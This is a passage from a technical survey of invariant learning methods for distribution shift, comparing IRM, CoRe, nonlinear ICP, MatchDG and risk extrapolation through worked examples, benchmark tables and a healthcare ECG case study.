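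The assumption that suits image classification depends on whether the task is causal or anticausal, and the two papers disagree about this. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen treat it as anticausal. Arjovsky and colleagues discuss the question in a dialogue between two fictional students. One argues that most supervised learning is causal, because the model imitates people who assign labels to pixels. If the annotators nearly always agree, the distribution of the label given the image is stable and ERM has a good chance of succeeding. The other replies with the example of an X-ray whose label comes from a biopsy. The tumor causes both the image and the label, and the distribution of the label given the image may change between environments.

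The disagreement is mostly about what the label means, which a dataset's name doesn't tell you. A photograph that an annotator labelled "glasses" fits the causal reading, but the same photograph fits the anticausal one if the person was asked to put on glasses before it was taken. Even in the causal case, a network trained on limited data can pick up a cue such as image quality, so ERM can be unreliable even when the labelling process is stable.

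| Method | Extra training data | What stays fixed | Shifts it guards against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear ICP | Environment labels or values, and measured candidate causes | Distribution of the target given its causal parents | Changes in the inputs that leave the target's equation alone |
| CoRe | ID labels for some examples | Core features given class and ID | Changes in style features that also vary within groups |
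| Anchor regression | Anchors | Linear equations and noise distribution | Shifts in directions in which the anchors act, with a size limit set by γ |
| IRM | Environment labels | Average label given the learned features | Changes that leave the target's average given its causes alone |

### How many environments IRM needs

Arjovsky and colleagues proved that, in a linear setting, invariance across the training environments can extend to all others, but the number of training environments they required grows with the size of the input. They had no such theorem for nonlinear models. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) worked out when IRM succeeds in a simple model with unlimited data. In this model, the label is 1 or −1, and the input is an invertible function of invariant and environmental features. The invariant features are Gaussian, with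 a mean that depends on the label in the same way in every environment, while the mean and variance of the dₑ environmental features also depend on the environment.

If that function is linear, the best predictor that uses only invariant features is the optimum of the IRM problem if and only if the number of training environments exceeds dₑ, apart from degenerate cases. For example, two environmental features with variance 1 might have means for label 1 of (2, 1) in one training environment and (1, 2) in the other. Their sum has mean 3 in both, so it predicts the label equally well in both and passes IRM's test. In a new environment with means (−1, −1), the sum points to the wrong label. With a third training environment like this one, the sum would have failed the test. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that with too few environments, a predictor that uses only environmental features can even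 have a lower training error than the best invariant one.

CoRe's theorem for strong shifts similarly requires at least as many grouped examples as style features. With 100 features to remove, IRM needs at least 101 environments in the linear model, while CoRe needs at least 100 grouped examples. Extra photographs of known people are usually easier to collect than new environments, but CoRe relies on the stronger assumption that everything that varies within a group is style.

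In the nonlinear case, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that nearly satisfies the IRMv1 penalty but still fails to generalize. It uses only the invariant features near the training environments and behaves like ERM elsewhere. The share of training data on which it differs from the ideal predictor shrinks exponentially as the number of environmental features grows. With 100 such features and one choice of the construction's radius, that share is below four in a million. In a test environment far enough from all the training environments, the predictor matches ERM on almost every input. If the environmental features there also reverse their link to the label strongly enough, its error approaches or exceeds 97.5%.

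This result shows that the objective cannot rule out a bad solution, but not that training would find one. Kamath and colleagues note that the construction relies on environments that barely overlap. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend their results to several alternatives to IRM, including a penalty on differences in loss between environments. They distinguish these methods from earlier work such as nonlinear ICP, where at least some of the relevant variables are observed, so formal guarantees are possible.

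### The gap between IRM and IRMv1

More environments do not always help, because IRMv1 tests a weaker condition than IRM. Kamath and colleagues reduced Colored MNIST to two binary inputs. X₁, the digit, disagrees with the label with probability 0.1 in every environment. X₂, the color, disagrees with the label with probability 0.2 in one training environment, 0.25 in the other and 0.9 in the test environment. They compared ERM and exact IRM with linear IRM, which allows only linear classifiers on top of the features and is the limit of IRMv1 as λ goes to infinity. With half the squared error as the loss, the test losses were 0.28 for ERM, 0.18 for exact IRM and 0.38 for linear IRM.

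Linear IRM therefore depended on the color more than ordinary training did. It requires that rescaling the whole prediction does not lower the loss, and a predictor that mixes digit and color in the right proportions can meet this condition in every environment of this family. That predictor has a lower training loss than the one based on the digit alone, so linear IRM selects it. Adding more training environments in which the color disagrees with the label less than 28% of the time does not change this result, however many are added. The failure appears only when the digit disagrees with the label less than about 15% or more than 85% of the time, so it does not occur in the original Colored MNIST, where the rate is 25%. In experiments with neural networks on the harder version, however, IRMv1 did about as well as ERM.

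Exact IRM can also select a predictor that does worse in new environments. Kamath and colleagues give a case with two invariant predictors, one with a loss of 0.47 in every environment and another whose loss varies. If the second has the lower loss in all the training environments, IRM selects it, although its worst loss in other environments is higher. They also prove that when the inputs take finitely many values and the environments vary smoothly in a strict mathematical sense, almost any two environments are enough to find the predictors that are invariant under exact IRM. For linear IRM, and for inputs with infinitely many values, their proof requires a continuum of environments.

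Finite samples also cause a problem because chance differences between environments can leave zero as the only exactly invariant predictor. In one example, changing the disagreement rates by at most 0.005 made linear IRM return zero. IRMv1 with a moderate λ was more stable.

### Repairs and remaining limits

Kamath and colleagues suggest requiring the classifier to be within a small margin ε of the best in each environment, to allow for sampling noise. They leave open how to implement this for exact IRM. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains another repair, risk extrapolation, which replaces the shared classifier with a penalty on differences in loss between environments. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proves that this idea can recover causal coefficients in a linear model. The causal predictor's expected squared error is the noise variance, so it is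 equal in all environments if the noise is stable. If the environments are also varied enough, any other predictor with equal error across them has a higher error.

The condition on the noise is a serious restriction. In the X₁ and X₂ example, the causal predictor's error is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so a penalty on unequal losses would count against it. Arjovsky and colleagues' objection to ICP's matching of residuals therefore applies to risk extrapolation too. Like IRM, risk extrapolation also depends on the choice of environments. *From Approximation to Emergence* lists the ways such objectives fail: too few environments, labels that do not separate the relevant mechanisms, features that are invariant but uninformative, and poor optimization.

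Other recent work uses only measured variables, which makes stronger guarantees possible. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) gives two conditions on the environments under which a set of inputs is invariant exactly when it contains all the causal parents and no effects of the target. The parents are then the smallest invariant set, and ICP's intersection would also return them if its tests were perfect. In the fertility data, three accepted sets had no variable in common, which shows how far real environments can be from this ideal. *Multi-environment Invariance Learning with Missing Data* (2026) extends a related linear method to incomplete data by filling in missing values and correcting the resulting bias.

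Finding an invariant predictor may be computationally impractical even with enough data from suitable environments. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) construct cases where a single invariant direction predicts the target and an exhaustive search can find it from a moderate number of samples. Under a hardness assumption about a related problem, no polynomial-time algorithm can find that direction with reasonable accuracy. They also measure how much the environments differ. For one class of shifts, the number of samples needed for recovery is inversely proportional to the square of that difference, so halving the difference quadruples the data needed.

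## How later research used the methods and tested their assumptions

Mahajan, Tople and Sharma (2020), in *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching*, looked for a way to guess the ID labels that CoRe requires. They describe the CoRe paper as perhaps the closest to their own and extend its causal model to training data from several labelled environments. In their model, a kind of object may be more common in some environments than in others, even within one class. The model also includes both the true class label, which gives rise to the object, and the recorded label, which a person assigns after looking at it. It therefore covers both the causal and the anticausal reading of image classification.

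### Matching examples of the same object

Many earlier methods looked for features whose distribution within each class is the same in every environment. Mahajan and colleagues give a small example where this approach fails. A stable quantity c determines the class, which is 1 if c is at least 0. The model's only inputs are x₁ = c + a and x₂ = a, where a is 1 in the first training environment, 2 in the second and 0 in the test environment.

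| Environment | a | c in class 1 | c in class 0 | x₁ in class 1 | x₁ in class 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | 1 | 1 to 3 | −2 to 0 | 2 to 4 | −1 to 1 |
| Training 2 | 2 | 0 to 2 | −3 to −1 | 2 to 4 | −1 to 1 |
| Test | 0 | 0 to 2 | −2 to 0 | 0 to 2 | −2 to 0 |

All values are spread evenly over their ranges. Within each class, x₁ has the same distribution in both training environments, and a cutoff of 1.5 separates the classes perfectly. In the test environment, the same cutoff misclassifies three quarters of class 1, and accuracy falls to 62.5%. Comparing a single object across environments reveals the problem. An object with c = 1.5 has x₁ = 2.5 in the first environment and x₁ = 3.5 in the second, but x₁ − x₂ is 1.5 in both.

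If the objects are known, the remedy is close to CoRe. Training minimizes the classification loss plus a penalty on the distance between a network's internal features for the same object in different environments. If they are unknown, the researchers' algorithm, MatchDG, estimates the pairs:

1. Pair each example at random with examples of the same class from other environments.
2. Train a network to give paired examples similar features, and examples of different classes dissimilar ones.
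3. Every few passes through the data, pair each example again, this time with the same-class examples from other environments whose features are now closest. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the features settle.
4. Train a classifier with the penalty, using the final pairs.

MatchDG assumes that two examples of the same class have more similar core features than two examples of different classes. On rotated handwritten digits, where the true pairs are known, 29% of its matches were correct, compared with 16% of matches based on an ordinary network's features.

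The table gives percent accuracy in unseen environments. For the digits, the last column gives results for training with the true pairs. For the X-rays, it gives results for MatchDG with additional pairs, each made of an image and an altered copy. The X-ray task is to detect pneumonia in images from a source left out of training. The researchers added a false cue by shifting all the healthy training images downward.

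| Task | ERM | IRM | MatchDG | With known pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, five training angles | 93.0 | 92.8 | 95.1 | 96.0 |
| Digits, two training angles | 59.7 | 59.5 | 69.7 | 80.4 |
| X-rays, tested on RSNA | 55.1 | 57.0 | 58.2 | 64.3 |
| X-rays, tested on ChexPert | 60.9 | 63.3 | 59.0 | 60.6 |
| X-rays, tested on NIH | 53.4 | 54.6 | 53.2 | 57.6 |

Known pairs helped more than guessed pairs in every row of the table, which supports CoRe's reliance on ID labels. But on the CheXpert images, neither form of matching beat ordinary training. The main comparisons also leave out CoRe, so they don't show whether matching internal features works better than penalizing the variance of predictions.

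Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches*, group CoRe, which matches logits, with MatchDG, which matches features, and ReLIC, which matches predicted probabilities. They also take the term "core factors" from the CoRe paper. They prove that a predictor is optimal in a new environment if its output never changes with style, its training loss is as low as possible, and every core feature of the new environment also occurs in training. Unlike CoRe's theorems, this one requires neither a linear model nor a small shift, but it assumes that the predictor is exactly invariant, which a finite set of pairs cannot guarantee.

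### Recovering the content of an image

CoRe and MatchDG are both designed to make a classifier rely on core features, but neither reconstructs them. Causal representation learning has the more ambitious aim of recovering latent causal variables from raw data such as pixels. In *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021) showed that learning from pairs of images can separate content from style without class labels.

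In their model, an image is x = f(c, s), where c is the content, s is the style and f is a smooth, invertible function. Changing the image's colors, for example, gives a second image f(c, s̃) with the same content and a different style. They then train an encoder to give both images the same output. If the output depended on style, it would differ for some pairs, so an encoder that matches every pair can use only content.

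A constant output would also pass this test, so training needs a second requirement that makes the encoder retain information. One can either make the encoder invertible or maximize the entropy of its output, which spreads the outputs out and prevents the encoder from merging different contents. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, the encoder recovers the content up to an invertible mapping. It might return c³ instead of c, for example, but it loses no content and includes no style. The proof allows content to influence style.

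Mahajan and colleagues, by contrast, proved that core features are not identifiable in their model, even when the objects are known. The two results are compatible because von Kügelgen and colleagues assume that f is invertible and accept any invertible transformation of the true features as an answer.

CoRe requires less from the data than an encoder that recovers content, but it also achieves less. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen wrote that the penalty can "steer the prediction" toward core features. A classifier that detects glasses can satisfy the penalty perfectly while ignoring the shape of the face, because only the classification loss determines which core features the classifier uses. An encoder that recovers content must also retain the face, which makes it useful for other tasks. Both methods rely on the pairs to define what counts as style.

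Yao, Rancati and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle*, credit the idea of invariance to three earlier works, including a 2018 paper by Heinze-Deml and colleagues, probably the one on nonlinear ICP. They build on the general principle, not its statistical tests. They show that 30 existing results on recovering latent variables are special cases of one theorem. Each result relies on a property that some of the latent variables share across data sets. In paired images, this property is the exact value of the content. In data from different interventions, it may be only the distribution of the variables that no intervention affected.

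Their theorem also requires that the shared property fail whenever the encoder uses a variable outside the invariant part. CoRe's first theorem similarly requires the training data to vary in every style direction.

Yao and colleagues conclude that the invariance need not be causal. In a synthetic test, methods designed for interventions recovered the latent variables from data that shared the right distributions, even when no valid intervention had produced the data. Causal assumptions are still needed to work out which latent variable affects which. In a small parallel, Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen note in the CoRe paper that their method works whichever way the arrow between class and ID points, since the penalty depends on which pictures share their core features.

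### Risk extrapolation

Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020) cite nonlinear ICP mainly to contrast it with their own method in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*. Their method works with deep networks, aims to predict rather than find causes, and requires equal average losses across environments rather than equal residual distributions. They say both versions of ICP test the residuals of a linear model, but only the linear version does. They did not compare the methods in experiments.

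With Rₑ as the average loss in environment e, the variant called V-REx chooses

θ to minimize Σₑ Rₑ(θ) + β · Var(R₁(θ), …, R_m(θ)).

On Colored MNIST, with the error rate as the loss, a predictor that uses only color has errors of 0.2 and 0.1 in the two training environments, while one that uses only shape has an error of 0.25 in both. Ordinary training minimizes the sum of the errors, so it selects the color predictor, whose sum is 0.3 rather than 0.5. Minimizing the worse of the two training errors also selects color, since 0.2 is less than 0.25. But the color predictor's errors have a variance of 0.0025, so V-REx selects the shape predictor once β exceeds 80. The shape predictor has a higher error in both training environments but avoids the color predictor's error of 0.9 in the test environment.

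Equal losses across environments identify a linear model's causal coefficients only if the environments vary enough. Krueger and colleagues prove that three different interventions on each input suffice if all causes are observed. Meeting this condition for a model with 20 inputs would take 60 interventions. In their proof, a wrong predictor can have equal losses only when the interventions set the input to solutions of a quadratic equation. Such an equation has at most two solutions, so a third intervention rules the predictor out.

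On the original Colored MNIST, V-REx reached 68.7% test accuracy, slightly more than IRM with the same settings. Krueger and colleagues then also made the mix of digits or colors differ between the training environments, and tried 340 random settings for each degree of difference. At some of the largest differences, IRM never beat chance and V-REx beat it in 2% to 24% of trials, so even the better method usually failed unless someone chose its settings well.

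Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Variance Penalization*, objected that V-REx lacked theoretical support. They replaced the variance with the standard deviation, so their objective is the mean loss across environments plus λ times the standard deviation. For the color predictor, the mean is 0.15 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so the objective is 0.3 when λ = 3. This equals the predictor's error in an environment where color agrees with the label 70% of the time, one step beyond the 90% and 80% seen in training. The penalty thus extends the trend between the training environments, and λ sets how far. The shape predictor has the lower objective once λ exceeds 2.

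CoRe's theorem for small shifts has the same form, but its standard deviation measures variation between pictures of the same object instead of between environments.

### Benchmark results

In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz introduced DomainBed, a suite for comparing such methods under equal conditions, and found that no method reliably outperformed ERM. Krueger and colleagues ran V-REx on the four DomainBed data sets that need the least computation, and chose the settings using only data from the training environments. The table gives accuracy in percent. The Colored MNIST figures come from DomainBed's version of the task and are not comparable with those above.

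| Method | Colored MNIST | VLCS | PACS | OfficeHome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 52.0 | 77.4 | 85.7 | 67.5 |
| IRM | 51.8 | 78.1 | 84.4 | 66.6 |
| V-REx | 52.1 | 77.9 | 85.8 | 66.7 |

No method beats ERM by more than a point on any data set, and both invariance methods score below it on OfficeHome. This is strong evidence that IRM and V-REx do not routinely improve on ERM. It is weaker evidence about CoRe, which uses ID labels that IRM and V-REx do not. On PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes, MatchDG scored 86.1% with a similar network, and 87.5% when it used pairs of original images and altered copies.

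The weak results may be partly due to large networks fitting their training data perfectly. If the training loss is zero in every environment, V-REx's penalty is zero because the losses are equal, and IRMv1's is zero because rescaling the output cannot reduce them. Mahajan and colleagues found that ordinary training also drove IRM's penalty toward zero, while the distance between matched examples remained. CoRe's penalty should remain too, because logits of 5 and 15 for two pictures of one person differ even though both give almost no loss. In *Unsupervised Representation Learning an Invariant Risk Minimization Perspective*, Norman and Meir (2025) cite a theoretical result by Wald and colleagues that fitting the training data perfectly rules out invariance, and a proof by Toyota and Fukumizu that IRM's objective leads to robust solutions under suitable assumptions.

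### Useful features that invariance removes

A method can also enforce invariance and still predict worse than necessary. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) studied predictors whose output should not change when only an irrelevant factor changes, such as the sentiment of a product review. They assumed that nobody has pairs of texts that differ only in that factor, so training has to enforce a statistical condition instead. The right condition depends on the causal direction. If the label causes the text, the prediction should be independent of the factor given the label. If the text causes the label and a hidden common cause links the label to the factor, the prediction should be independent of the factor without conditioning on the label.

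Choosing the wrong condition can make a model less robust. In one experiment, models used Amazon reviews to predict whether a product was clothing. A product's category influences what reviewers write, and a penalty meant for the opposite causal direction made the model more sensitive to swapped positive and negative adjectives than using no penalty. CoRe avoids part of this problem by directly comparing predictions on paired examples, but such pairs are hard to produce for text.

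Veitch and colleagues also prove that the best invariant predictor does not always have the lowest worst-case loss. Suppose that enthusiastic reviewers write longer, more detailed reviews, and readers find these more helpful. A predictor of helpfulness that is invariant to sentiment must ignore length and detail, even if they are informative in every environment. CoRe has a similar weakness. A cough that comes and goes would vary between recordings of the same patient, so CoRe's penalty would discourage the model from using it, although it could be a reliable sign of illness.

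### Diagnostic models in healthcare

At Apple, Heinze-Deml returned to this problem as the last of six authors on *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare* (Blaas, Goliński and colleagues, 2024). The paper examines models that diagnose a disease Y from a measurement X, such as an electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity. A patient characteristic V, such as age or body mass index, also affects the measurement. Blaas, Miller and colleagues (2023) presented an earlier version, *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness in Health*, at a conference workshop.

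The result depends on how V is related to the disease. The CoRe paper and several later ones deal with a spurious link between the two. But V can also cause the disease, as when a high body mass index thickens the heart muscle. Blaas and colleagues prove that if V causes the disease and only the distribution of V changes, the probability of disease given both X and V stays the same, while the probability given X alone generally does not. They conclude that common invariant learning methods will generally not be robust in this setting, and they recommend giving V to the model as an input.

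One of their simulations has two groups of patients. The disease raises the average measurement from −1 to 1 in group A and lowers it from 3 to −3 in group B, with a standard deviation of 1 throughout. In group A 80% of patients are ill, and in group B 90%. If group B makes up 40% of all patients, someone with a measurement of 3 has about a 62% chance of being ill. If group B's share rises to 90%, that chance drops to about 11%, although nothing has changed within either group. A doctor who knows the patient's group avoids this problem, because a measurement of 3 almost certainly means illness in group A and health in group B.

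A predictor trained on the measurement alone, when group B made up 40% of the data, did worse than random guessing once group B's share passed 80%. The predictor that also used the group stayed at the best achievable accuracy. Blaas and colleagues tested one invariant method, by Makar and colleagues, which learns features of X that are independent of V. It was not robust even with the most favorable settings. They did not test CoRe, ICP or IRM. In another simulation with a spurious link, the invariant method was slightly more robust than the predictor based on X alone, while adding V did not guarantee robustness and could do harm. The advice therefore holds only for someone who knows which kind of link is present.

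The recommendation is consistent with nonlinear ICP. If the environment changes only the distribution of V, the disease is independent of the environment given V, or given V and X together, but not given X alone. ICP would therefore accept {V} and {V, X} and return their intersection, V, which is the correct cause. For diagnosis, however, using V alone would mean predicting heart disease from age and ignoring the ECG. Using V and X together is just as stable and far more informative, so the causes alone are the wrong inputs here.

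Blaas and colleagues found little benefit in their test on real data, which used 21,837 ECG recordings from 18,885 patients. They raised the share of patients over 74 in the test data from 25% to as much as 90%. Adding age as an input slightly improved the detection of heart attacks and conduction disturbances, but the gains did not extend to all four diagnostic categories. It did not reduce the models' ability to rank ill patients above healthy ones. They suggest that the disease may affect the ECG much more strongly than age affects the disease, or that the network may not have learned to use age properly. They also checked that the rate of each diagnosis within each age group stayed roughly constant. This was bound to hold because they had created the shift by resampling patients according to age, but it might not hold at a new hospital.
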